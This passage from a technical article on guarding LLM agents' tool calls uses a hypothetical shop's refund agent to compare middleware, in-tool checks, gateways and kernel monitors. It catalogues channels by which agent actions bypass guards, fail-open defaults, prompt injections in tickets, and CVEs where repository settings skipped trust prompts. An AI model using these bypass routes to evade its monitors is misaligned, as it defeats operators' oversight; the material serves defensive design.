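Binding the approval to the arguments gives stronger protection. Google demonstrates a technique that could do this in an agent that writes to a database. The agent's record includes a keyed hash, which a guard in front of the database recomputes just before the write. If the record has changed, the hashes differ and the guard can refuse the write. Google's agent holds the key, so a valid hash shows which agent produced the record, but not whether a person approved it. The shop could have its approval page sign the order number, the amount and the call's identifier, and have `issue_refund` verify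 the signature before it pays. The signing key would have to be inaccessible to the agent and its middleware, since any component with the key could sign its own changes.

### Missing logs, repeated steps and conflicting records

A short-circuit can leave a gap in the audit log. Microsoft's sample code lists a cache before a component that logs debugging information. If the cache has an answer, it returns it without calling the next component, and the log gets no entry. Similarly, if a guard refused a refund before the logger ran, the shop would have no record of the attack it stopped.

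Listing the logger first fixes that gap, but it then records the calls the model proposed, which may differ from those that ran. A second logger in the innermost position would record the calls that reached the tool. In LangChain, a guard that jumps from `before_model` to the end of the run also skips the `after_model` hooks, so the shop should record the outcome of a run at `after_agent`. CopilotKit warns that LangChain silently ignores a jump the developer has not declared, so the model call goes ahead despite the guard's decision.

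When a tool call is retried, the order of the components determines which steps repeat. LangChain says that in per-call mode the approval component should come before any component that retries tools or handles errors, so that it encloses them. One approval then covers all attempts, so the supervisor is not prompted repeatedly, but the retries could pay a customer three times. The refund rule should therefore come after the retry component, so that it checks each attempt. If the first payment went through despite a timeout, and the shop's database already shows it, the rule blocks the second attempt. The payment system still needs a unique key for each refund in case the database has not yet recorded the payment.

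When a per-call approval resumes, LangChain also reruns the components listed before it, up to the pause. A counter in one of them would count each approved refund twice, so LangChain requires these components to have no side effects before they pass the call on.

For the shop, these constraints lead to a list like this, in which all the components use `wrap_tool_call`:

```python
middleware=[
    audit_log,         # writes its entry after the call returns
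    privacy,           # restores real values, hides them in results
    injection_filter,  # reads results before privacy hides them
    approval,          # per-call mode, shows the real values
    retry_tool,        # repeats calls that time out
    refund_rule,       # checks every attempt just before it runs
]
```

With this list, the supervisor may waste time approving a refund that the last rule then rejects. That rule only reads data, so the shop can safely run it before the approval step as well.

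Guards can also overwrite each other's records. When several LangChain components update the same state field around a model call, the outermost component's value is kept by default. For example, if a thorough inner filter sets a field named `risk` to "high" and a simple word list further out sets it to "low", the final value is "low". LangChain lets developers define a reducer, a function that combines old and new values. A reducer that keeps the higher risk would give the same result in any order, as the maximum did earlier.

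In 2005, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker also presented Polymer, a system for combining security policies in Java programs, whose design offers a way to keep denied refunds out of the running total. Each policy has one function that only suggests how to treat an action, and others that update the policy's records once the system follows the suggestion. One policy can therefore query another without side effects. A developer can imitate this in the Claude Agent SDK by checking the total in `PreToolUse` and increasing it in `PostToolUse`, which runs only after the refund. Two simultaneous refunds could still both be checked against the old total and pass, so a strict limit needs an atomic update in the payment database.

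### How errors add up

If any guard can block a call, every additional guard brings its own false alarms. Suppose three guards each wrongly block 1% of legitimate calls, their errors are independent, and a run has 20 tool calls. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 20) = 1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

With one guard, the chance of a false alarm would be 18%. Keeping it at 5% with three guards would require each guard to wrongly block no more than about one call in 1,170. In the shop's short run of three tool calls, the three guards would cause a false alarm about 9% of the time. A false alarm does not always ruin the run, because the model may find another way to finish.

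The 45% figure assumes that errors are independent, and the true share of runs with a false alarm could be lower or higher. Three guards making 20 decisions each produce an average of 0.6 false alarms per run, however the errors are related. If the errors cluster in a few odd tickets, far fewer than 45% of runs have a false alarm. In the extreme case, where every error falls in the same 1% of runs, the share is 1%. If no run has more than one false alarm, the share rises to 60%.

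Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring two guards to agree before an action is blocked. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does this, because its second stage reviews only what the first has flagged. At the rates Anthropic published, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one action in about 83% of runs with 20 independent actions, and both stages together would do so in about 8%. However, the two stages together also missed more of the real unauthorised actions than the first stage alone.

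The opposite hope is that several guards will catch nearly everything when any one of them can block. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, all three miss only 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But the correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

The last two factors are often much larger than 10%, because filters with similar training tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks overall, 5% of attacks are in a style that none of the three recognises, and the filters' errors on the other attacks are independent. All three then miss about 5% of attacks, which is 50 times the optimistic estimate. An attacker who can open unlimited tickets will look for that style and use it every time.

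ChannelGuard's gates were an extreme case because they all compared text with the same list of attack phrases. Even placing gates at every handoff hardly reduced the success of reworded injections. A second text filter from another developer might do better, but the shop would have to measure how many attacks it catches that the first filter misses. The refund rule is a more reliable addition because it never reads the ticket, so it blocks a $1,000 refund for a $40 lamp however the ticket is worded.

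## Which actions happen without any guard deciding on them?

The refund rule checks only refunds made through `issue_refund`. Suppose the shop adds a fourth tool, `run_code`, so that the agent can total the spreadsheets that business customers attach to their tickets. If a script contacts the payment service directly, the hook on `issue_refund` does not run. If the script can also use the payment credentials, it could send money out of the shop's account without triggering any of the refund tool's guards.

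Such gaps are gaps in coverage, the share of the kinds of action an agent can take that reach a given guard. Even when an action reaches a guard, the guard can fail to decide on it if the guard crashes or times out and the framework continues without it.

### Gaps that the frameworks document

The input and output guardrails in OpenAI's SDK cover only the start and end of a run, so checking every tool call requires tool guardrails. But these apply only to function tools, which the developer builds with `tool()`. OpenAI says they don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or patch files. It suggests approval steps for shell commands and other sensitive actions.

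Products that attach to these hooks can have the same gaps. According to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the company's Python guard attaches as a tool input guardrail. It does not cover hosted tools, computer and shell tools, agents used as tools, or tools the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to separate tool servers. If the shop replaced its own `issue_refund` function with an MCP server run by the payment company, this guard would no longer cover refunds.

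In the Claude Agent SDK, many of the gaps involve the shell. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook stops the `Write` and `Edit` tools from changing `.env`, but it does not run if the agent writes to the file with a shell command. A deny rule such as `Edit(//secrets/**)` covers more. According to Anthropic, it blocks writes to that folder by all the built-in file tools and by recognised shell commands such as `tee`. A script that opens a file there directly can still write to it, and Anthropic recommends an operating-system sandbox for such cases.

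Small mistakes in a rule can also leave actions unguarded. A path rule that begins with `Write` instead of `Edit` matches no call, because `Edit` rules govern all the tools that write files. Anthropic warns that a hook matcher for an MCP server needs `.*` after the server's name, or it matches none of the server's tools. Hooks for the shell tool have run on shell commands that the agent starts through another tool, `Monitor`, only since Claude Code 2.1.314. A developer who wrote such a hook for an earlier version may have assumed that it already covered those commands.

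### Actions inside scripts

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents, to see how often developers want rules that depend on what a program does after it starts. The files contained 1,361 policies, such as "run the full test suite before committing". A tool-call guard can recognise a `git commit` command that the agent issues directly, but it misses the same command inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

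| What is needed to check the policy | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| The contents of files | 38% |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% |
| The order of several actions, or the flow of data between them | 16% |
| A judgment about reasoning or style | 17% |

The second and third rows, 45% of the policies, concern events that the operating system's kernel can observe. Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. The kernel can therefore observe these events whether the command came from a tool call or from a script.

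Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, enforces rules there. This one requires a successful test before every commit:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

ActPlane tracks which programs have run and which files have influenced others. The agent may add rules, because it can find out which test command a project uses, but it cannot weaken rules loaded before it started. When ActPlane blocks an action, it returns the rule that applied and an explanation of how to comply, while an ordinary sandbox would return only a brief permission error.

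In one benchmark, ActPlane resolved at least twice as many policy violations as each of four alternatives, while slowing agents by 1.9%. One of the alternatives also worked in the kernel but gave the agent no explanation, so better coverage can't explain the whole advantage. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it.

A rule that matches a command by name doesn't apply to a different program with the same effect. ActPlane also doesn't inspect file contents, so it can't enforce the largest group of policies in the table.

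### Fifteen channels and eight positions

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared the positions of guards more systematically. They listed 15 channels through which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of guards:

- no guard at all
- a gateway, which is a separate network service that checks traffic, in front of tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's protocol
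- that gateway, with direct network connections blocked
- a gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked
- the harness's own permission system
- that permission system plus a gateway for HTTP tool servers
- a policy engine inside the harness process
- checks in the kernel

The table gives their predictions for the main arrangements. "Harness" stands for the three arrangements with checks in the harness, which have identical predictions. "Depends" means that the outcome varies with how the developer has connected the parts.

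| Channel | HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | missed | missed | checked | missed |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Program started by the harness | missed | missed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | missed | blocked | missed | checked |
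| Local helper service | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server over input and output pipes | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server over another local connection | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server called from inside another tool | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Delegation to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
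| Task handed to a scheduler or background service | missed | missed | missed | depends |
| Program that keeps running after the tool call ends | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | missed | depends | missed | checked |
| Request to a tool server that isn't a tool call | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | missed | missed | missed | checked |

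Some of these channels are ordinary parts of business software. Suppose `issue_refund` only puts the refund in a queue, and a background job pays everything in the queue at midnight. A guard on the tool checks the entry but not the payment. If somebody corrects the queued amount before midnight, the shop pays an amount that no guard has checked.

According to Toyoda and colleagues, five channels bypass guards at both the gateway and the harness: operations by the harness's own code, local helpers, scheduled tasks, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. The first is debatable. Their example is Claude Code's tools for reading and writing files, but a `PreToolUse` hook runs before those tools and checks the requested path, though not the file operation itself.

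Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining positions below the kernel adds information but no coverage. In their main example, a gateway and the harness's permissions both describe the same tool calls, and no such combination reaches the five channels. But the conclusion is too broad, because the harness checks programs that a gateway misses, and blocking network access stops direct connections that the harness misses. A developer who uses both the harness's checks and blocked network access therefore covers more channels than with either alone.

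The kernel position covers 13 of the 15 channels unconditionally but offers much less information. Kernel monitoring records file paths, network addresses and process history, but not which tool or session an operation belongs to or what the data contained. It also picks up unrelated programs on the same machine. For the shop, it could show that a program connected to the payment service, but not whether the refund was for $40 or $1,000, so it couldn't apply the rule about order totals.

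### Comparing a guard's records with the kernel's

A guard's log omits actions that never reached the guard. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recorded kernel events with a separate sensor and treated the guard's log entries as claims to verify. They replayed the same 15 actions in every run, without a language model, and classified each as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.

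Seven actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, made direct network connections or accessed credentials without going through a tool call.

| Arrangement | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP gateway | only those sent over HTTP checked | all bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | all checked | two prevented, six bypassed |
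| Harness | all checked | all bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | all bypassed | seven checked, one bypassed |

Together, the harness and the kernel would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, missing only one kind of network message that ActPlane did not yet monitor. But ActPlane checked far fewer actions than a kernel guard could in theory, because the predictions counted tool calls to servers as checked and ActPlane checked none of them. The kernel column in the earlier table is therefore an upper limit, and a real product's coverage depends on which events its developers chose to monitor. Installing such a product may also take some work, since ActPlane failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

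The measurements cover only four of the 15 channels, and the other predictions rest on analysis of the designs. The researchers drew up the list of channels with the help of two AI models and have not proved that it is complete. A "checked" action went through the guard, but the guard may have decided wrongly or not read the relevant part. NVIDIA's LangChain middleware, for example, skips the arguments of tool calls.

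A call can also change after a guard checks it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) observed what each component received as calls passed from the model to the program that carries them out. All ten harnesses tested changed calls. The study mainly concerned reliability. In failures from real use, judges given only the agent's record blamed the model 95.1% of the time, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half of the failures. For a guard, such changes create the same time-of-check to time-of-use flaw as a component that alters a refund after approval. The study's remedy, INTACT, either delivers a call in a form that the faulty component can't alter or refuses it. It recovered 79.2% of the failures that involved a changed call.

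### When the guard itself fails

A guard that calls a model or a database will sometimes crash or time out. The action then proceeds if the guard fails open and stops if it fails closed. An action also proceeds without a decision when a parallel guard finishes only after the tool has run.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a check cannot run, for example because the developer misspelled the name of its model, the library reports that it found no violation, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. The application then can't distinguish a harmless message from an unchecked one. With `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the library raises an exception instead. The names can mislead, because OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict mode "Fail-Secure Mode".

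When a hook fails, Claude Code's behaviour depends on whether the developer wrote the hook as a callback (a function in the application that uses the Agent SDK), a shell command or a request to a web service. The table shows what happens to a tool call when its `PreToolUse` hook fails, by default and with the strict setting `onFailure: "block"`.

| Failure | Callback, default | Callback, strict | Command or HTTP hook, default | Command or HTTP hook, strict |
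|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | continues | blocked | continues | blocked |
| Timeout | blocked | blocked | continues | blocked |
| No output, but no error | continues | blocked | continues | continues |

"Continues" means the call goes on to the remaining permission steps. In the shop, a refund might still reach the supervisor, unless `issue_refund` is on the list of allowed tools.

Several details of these hooks are easy to get wrong:

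- A command hook that ends with exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, does not by itself block the call. Exit code 2 does.
- A web service can't refuse a call by returning an HTTP error such as 403 ("Forbidden"), unless the hook uses the strict setting. It has to report success and put the refusal in the body of its response.
- A callback that catches its own error and returns an empty object has not failed as far as the SDK is concerned, so the strict setting doesn't help.
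- If the path to a hook's script contains a typing error, the hook never runs. By default, Claude Code shows an error notice and the action goes ahead.

On Windows, some command hooks block the call by default when they fail, but stop doing so once somebody installs Git for Windows. An explicit `onFailure` setting avoids this, but requires a recent version of Claude Code. For callbacks, the SDK does not start a query if the installed version doesn't support the option, so an outdated installation can't silently ignore it.

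LangChain tends to stop when something goes wrong. According to LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware*, an exception raised while a tool runs halts the agent unless the developer turns it into an error message for the model. LangChain's *MiddlewareError* documents that the JavaScript version throws a dedicated error when a middleware component fails. If a wrap-style guard crashes before it calls the handler, the tool does not run. Some guards block by raising an exception, as LangChain's component for personal data does under its "block" strategy. An application that catches every exception and continues could therefore undo a deliberate refusal.

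LangChain also advises developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent. This suits a logger, but a developer could easily follow the advice in a guard by catching the error and running the tool anyway. The refund rule can keep the agent running and still fail closed:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refund_guard(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] != "issue_refund":
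        return handler(request)
    try:
        verdict, reason = check_refund_call(call["args"])
    except Exception:
        verdict, reason = "reject", "The refund check is unavailable."
    if verdict != "allow":
        return ToolMessage(reason, tool_call_id=call["id"])
    return handler(request)
```

`check_refund_call` looks up the order and applies the earlier rules. The guard stops the refund on any verdict other than "allow", including an unexpected one. The last line stays outside the `try` block because the payment may raise its own exception. If the guard caught a timeout from the payment service, it would report to the model that the refund had not run, when the money might already have left the account.

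### When failing open is defensible

If a guard fails closed, its own errors block legitimate actions. If it fails once in 1,000 calls and the failures are independent, about 2% of runs with 20 tool calls will have at least one failure. An outage of the guard's model would stop every run, and someone under pressure might remove the guard.

Failing open can be reasonable when a missed check does little harm, or when another guard that fails closed protects the dangerous action. The shop could let its filter for abusive language fail open, because an undetected insult does less harm than an unanswered ticket. It could also let the injection filter on `read_ticket` fail open if the refund rule and the approval step fail closed. An injected ticket could then reach the model during an outage, but it couldn't trigger a $1,000 refund for a $40 lamp. The apology email would still need its own check,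 because the refund rule doesn't prevent data leaks.

A low failure rate alone does not justify failing open on the payment itself. If the guard fails on one ticket in 1,000, an attacker who opens 700 tickets has about an even chance of getting at least one failure. Failures may also depend on the content of the ticket, in which case an attacker may be able to cause one deliberately.

When an action can wait, such as a refund, a guard whose check fails can send the request to a supervisor instead of approving or rejecting it. In the Claude Agent SDK, a callback can do this by catching its own error and returning "ask". This works for a few failures a day. In a long outage, the supervisor would get every refund request, with less information than usual, and would probably review them less carefully.

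### A test for an active guard

LangChain recommends testing each middleware component on its own before adding it to an agent. Such a test can show that the refund rule rejects a $1,000 refund, but not that the agent uses the rule. To check that, a developer can issue an action that the policy must deny, then confirm that the guard refused it and that it had no effect.

Before every measurement, Toyoda and colleagues issue a forbidden action and continue only if the guard refuses it and records the denial, because a guard's program can be running before it starts enforcing anything. For each action denied during the measurement, they also verify that the kernel recorded no trace of the effect.

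In the shop, the test could look like this:

1. Create an order for $40 in the payment service's test environment, with the buyer logged in and verified, so that only the amount breaks a rule.
2. Replace the model with a short program that always proposes `issue_refund` for $41 on that order. A real model might decline to propose the refund, and the guard would then have nothing to refuse.
3. Run the agent with its normal configuration, and check that the guard's log and the tool result both contain the refusal.
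4. Look in the payment service's own records for a refund. If the service processes refunds in batches, wait until the next batch has finished.
5. Repeat the test with $40 and check that the refund goes through. Without this step, a broken connection to the payment service would look like a successful guard.

Both observations in steps 3 and 4 are necessary, because each can mislead without the other:

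| | No refund in the payment records | Refund in the payment records |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal recorded** | The guard works for this call | The refusal did not hold, or the refund took another route |
| **No refusal recorded** | Something else stopped the refund, and the guard may be inactive | The refund bypassed the guard, or the guard allowed it |

A similar test can show what happens when the guard itself fails. For callbacks, Anthropic suggests making the function raise an error and then asking the agent to run a shell command. For command hooks, the developer can point the hook at a missing script and ask for a harmless command such as `ls`. With the strict setting, Claude Code blocks the call and gives the hook failure as the reason in the tool result. Without it, `ls` runs despite the missing script.

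Each test covers only one route, so the shop should repeat it for the website, the nightly batch job and every agent that can issue refunds, and again after renaming a tool or upgrading the framework. The guard on `issue_refund` won't run for scripts that `run_code` starts, so the shop can test those by having a script attempt a harmless connection to the payment service's test address and checking that the network or the operating system blocks it.

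## Should enforcement sit in framework hooks or in application code?

The shop could enforce its refund rule in at least four places: in middleware, inside the `issue_refund` function, in a gateway between the agent and the payment service, or in the payment service itself. Framework developers tend to recommend hooks. Others prefer the tool's own code, or want the decision made outside the agent's process. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the facts available to a check and the ways to bypass it depend on where it runs.

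### The argument for each place

Microsoft points out that hooks make it easy to apply one policy to many tools without editing them. If the shop's agent had 30 tools, some of them from other companies, one component could log every call and apply the same rules to it, and changing the policy would mean editing one file. LangChain's middleware list has the same advantage.

A hook can also take the conversation into account. Microsoft's announcement of the Agent Control Specification, a format for agent policies, gives the example of a Slack access token. The token is harmless while the agent posts meeting summaries, but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can check whether the token permits a post, but not whether the post is still safe given what the agent has read.

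The main argument for application code is that a check inside `issue_refund` runs whenever anything calls that function. The shop's staff website and nightly batch job may issue refunds without any agent, and middleware wouldn't check those refunds. OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect supports this argument, but it doesn't settle the dispute because OpenAI's own tool guardrails are hooks attached to a single tool.

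Microsoft objects that rules in application code are hard to audit, reuse and move to another framework. The first two objections are fair for a company with dozens of agents written by different teams. The third is weak because a refund check written as a plain Python function doesn't depend on any framework, whereas Microsoft itself complains that companies have to rewrite hook-based policies for each one. Microsoft was also promoting an alternative to both hooks and application code, so it had a reason to stress their faults.

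The argument for running the check in a separate process is that the agent can't switch it off. Middleware and tool functions are ordinary code in the agent's program, so a careless edit or a script with write access to the program's files can remove them. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends independent limits on files, networks, identities and projects in addition to tool guardrails and approvals.

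### One refund rule in four places

The rule is the one from `check_refund`: the customer must own the order, and all refunds together must not exceed the order total.

A check in middleware receives the tool's name and arguments. It can also read the messages and look up the order and the logged-in customer. The agent's developers maintain it. The batch job and scripts that `run_code` starts bypass the check, and so does a new agent if its developer forgets to register the component. If the shop replaces LangChain, somebody has to rewrite and retest the hook.

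The check inside `issue_refund` can read the arguments and the shop's database, but normally not the conversation. It has the customer's identity only if the application passes it in. The people who maintain the order system would also maintain this check. Switching frameworks would change only the lines that register the function as a tool. A program that contacts the payment service without calling the function bypasses the check.

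A gateway receives the request on its way to the payment service. It has the order number, the amount and the caller's credential, and it can look up the order total if the shop gives it access to the database. The login session stays in the application, so the gateway can check that the order belongs to the customer only if the application attaches a signed statement of who the customer is. A platform or security team would probably maintain the gateway for all the shop's agents, and a new framework would need only the gateway's address. A program can bypass the gateway if it has the payment key and can reach the payment service directly.

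The payment service has the best record of the money, including the original charge and a refund that a colleague made by phone an hour ago, but it doesn't have the ticket or the login session. It checks every refund made through it, whichever program sends the request, so the checks still apply if the shop changes agent frameworks. However, the shop can change only the settings that the payment company offers, and money can still leave by other means, such as a gift voucher.

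The table assumes that each place applies as much of the rule as its information allows.

| Request | Middleware | `issue_refund` | Gateway | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes $1,000 for Maria's $40 lamp | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The batch job calls `issue_refund` for the same $1,000 | missed | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| A script asks the payment service for the same $1,000 | missed | missed | stopped if there is no direct route | stopped |
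| The agent proposes $1,000 for a stranger's $1,200 sofa | stopped | stopped | stopped only with a signed identity | missed |
| The agent issues a $1,000 gift voucher with another tool | stopped if the rule covers that tool | missed | missed | missed |

A check in the payment service is the hardest to bypass, but it can't determine whose order the agent is refunding. Both checks inside the agent's program can, but a script bypasses them. The shop therefore needs to enforce the rule in at least two places.

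### Taking the credentials away from the agent

A gateway adds little protection if the payment key also sits in the agent's environment. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, designed a system for managing cloud servers in which the agent never has credentials that could change anything. A separate service, the control plane, holds them all. A request goes like this:

1. The model receives a description of the servers in which tokens such as `Node-A7x` replace the real identifiers.
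2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, with a target and a justification. For example, it may propose to shut down `Node-A7x` because its memory is exhausted.
3. The control plane finds the real server and applies fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting production databases.
4. The control plane compares the justification with its own measurements. If the model blames high processor load and the load is only 15%, the control plane refuses.
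5. If the request passes both checks, the control plane creates a short-lived credential for this action and carries it out. If a check can't finish, nothing happens.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The fixed rules stopped 2,325 of these, and the comparison with measurements stopped the other 175. The perfect score is limited evidence because every unsafe request either broke a rule or contradicted the measurements, which is what the two checks test. The shop would also get less from step 4. It could compare "the parcel never arrived" with the carrier's delivery record, but it has no measurement that shows whether a lamp is broken.

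He and Yu state that their guarantees hold only if every change goes through the control plane. For the shop, this means keeping the payment key in the gateway and removing it from the agent, the batch job and every developer's test script.

The control plane added a median of 12.4 milliseconds per request, and 95% of requests took no more than about 21.7 milliseconds. Evaluating the fixed rules took over half of the median time. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) reports that a policy check inside the agent's own process takes under 0.1 milliseconds, but doesn't describe how this was measured. At these rates, a run with 20 tool calls would spend roughly 250 milliseconds on control plane checks, or under 2 milliseconds on checks inside the process. The run's many model calls would take far longer than either, so speed is a poor reason to keep a payment check inside the process.

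### Holding back what a script does

Neither the gateway nor the payment service controls what `run_code` does with files. A script could upload a business customer's spreadsheet to a stranger's server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor, developed mostly at Google DeepMind, for agents that run arbitrary commands. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the real files, traces its system calls, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It then checks the observed effects against a policy written in Lean. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

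The policy can depend on earlier commands. In one example, an agent may upload `report.txt`, which is public, but not a sensitive list of servers:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`, and Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the list of servers into `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report sensitive.
3. The agent runs the same upload command as in step 1, and Tether refuses.

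A rule that checked only the command's text would have to treat steps 1 and 3 alike. Tether tracks the label through any number of intermediate copies.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode by replaying recorded runs from two collections of programming and system administration tasks.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
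| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions all took place in the foreground and fitted Tether's model. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not analyse, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as sabotaged code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues count 28% of runs in one collection and 22% in the other as needing a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. They refined the policy on the benchmarks' recorded runs, so a company with different tasks should expect more than 4.7% false alarms.

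Most of the 74 false alarms were understandable. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 came from commands that opened secret files incidentally, such as a search of the whole disk. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used.

A guard moved out of the process can still have faults. An early version of one such guard let through 40% of the attacks by another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers could trace each successful attack to a specific fault and fix it, and after two rounds of repairs, none succeeded.

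For the shop, Tether could stop a script from sending a customer's spreadsheet to an unapproved address. It couldn't enforce the order total, because the prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests and so couldn't read the amount in a real payment request. Sistla and colleagues also plan to replace the prototype's current tracing method because it is too slow.

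### What happened to middleware in Next.js

Web developers had a similar dispute earlier. In Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, middleware runs before a request reaches a page, and some developers used it to check whether a visitor was logged in. In March 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-29927*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, warned that attackers could bypass authorization checks in middleware.

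According to Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), the framework used an internal marker to recognise requests that the middleware had already handled, to avoid running it on them in an endless loop. Because the marker was part of the request, an outsider could add it to their own request, and the server would skip the middleware and deliver the page. A login check in the page's own code would still have run.

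The flaw affected self-hosted Next.js sites but not those hosted by Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare, because a separate system handled their routing. This gives some support to enforcing security outside the process, although Vercel says its own protection was incidental.

Vercel wrote afterwards that it doesn't recommend middleware as the only protection for a page. The maintainers have also renamed the feature "proxy", and Next.js' *Renaming Middleware to Proxy* recommends it only as a last resort. Next.js' *proxy.js*, updated in November 2026, tells developers to verify permissions inside each Server Function (a function on the server that a web page can call), because moving a function or editing a matcher can otherwise silently remove the proxy's protection. The maintainers still consider the proxy useful for quick preliminary checks, such as redirecting visitors who lack permission for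 a page.

The parallel with agents is imperfect because a website visitor controls the whole request, whereas a customer who opens a ticket controls only text that the model reads. That text can't set an internal marker in the harness unless some component copies it there. But in both kinds of middleware, other code decides whether the check runs. The `security_validated` entry in Microsoft's sample code is such an internal marker, and a refund tool can silently lose its hook when it is renamed, just as a Next.js function can silently lose its protection.

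### When the guard is the way in

Every guard is additional code with its own permissions. Hooks in Claude Code run with the user's full permissions and no sandbox, according to PromptLayer, which makes prompt management software. Developers can define hooks in several settings files, including a project file that can be shared with the project's code. A team can use this file to run the same guards on every machine, but a stranger's repository can also contain hooks, and a hook can run any command.

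Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder. Three advisories describe flaws in that safeguard, all of which Anthropic has fixed:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reported that code in a project could run before the user had answered. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, connected the flaw to hooks and other configuration in the project's files.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* describes a repository whose settings selected `bypassPermissions` mode. Claude Code then skipped the question about trust as well.
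- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a repository that could pass for a folder the user already trusted. Claude Code then ran the repository's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess the name of a trusted folder.

Google fixed a related flaw in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an outsider's files could load as the agent's configuration and run commands before the sandbox started. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Google said it affected only headless mode, in which the agent runs unattended.

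These attacks all used the files that configure the guards to run commands or turn off the prompts, and none depended on a guard misclassifying an action.

`run_code` exposes the shop's agent to a risk comparable to opening a stranger's repository. If the harness loads its settings from a folder that scripts can write to, a script in one run could add `issue_refund` to the allowed tools for the next run. The shop should keep the guards' code and settings where the agent's account on the machine can read but not change them. Anthropic also supports settings that the machine's operator manages.

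Outside guards also have weak points. A gateway that holds the payment key for every agent is a more valuable target than one agent's hook. Tether depends on the Linux kernel, a tracing layer, a file system driver and a network proxy, which is far more code than Anderson's requirement of a small, verifiable monitor allows. The check inside `issue_refund` adds the least risk because it is a few lines long and runs with permissions the function already has.

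### Designs that use several places

Some products let developers choose the place for each check. UiPath, a company that makes automation software, offers its guards for LangChain agents in two forms. As middleware, they all go into one list where the developer creates the agent. As decorators, which are annotations above a function, they sit beside the code they protect:

```python
@guardrail(
    validator=CustomValidator(lambda args: args["amount"] > 100),
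    action=BlockAction(detail="This refund needs a supervisor."),
    stage=GuardrailExecutionStage.PRE,
    name="Refund limit",
)
@tool
def issue_refund(order: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund an order."""
    ...
```

UiPath recommends middleware for keeping one agent's whole policy together, and decorators for reusing a check across agents or guarding code outside an agent. Because a decorator works on a plain function, the shop could decorate the function that sends the payment and have both the agent's tool and the batch job call it. The check would still depend on UiPath's library, but no longer on how the developer assembled the agent.

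Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit in April with adapters for the hooks of LangChain, CrewAI, Google's ADK and its own Agent Framework. Siddique's examples for Microsoft's Agent Framework attach four middleware components, which log actions, apply the policy, restrict the agent to a list of tools and look for unusual behaviour. One sample application is a retail agent with rules against refund fraud. The samples show how to connect the parts, but Siddique does not report how many attacks they stop.

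In the toolkit, an agent can declare which actions it plans to take, and the developer chooses what happens if it departs from the plan. The "soft-block" option lets the action go ahead but lowers the agent's trust score and triggers an alert. Siddique's sample code uses this option for an agent that transfers funds. The shop would need "hard-block" for refunds, because that option stops the action.

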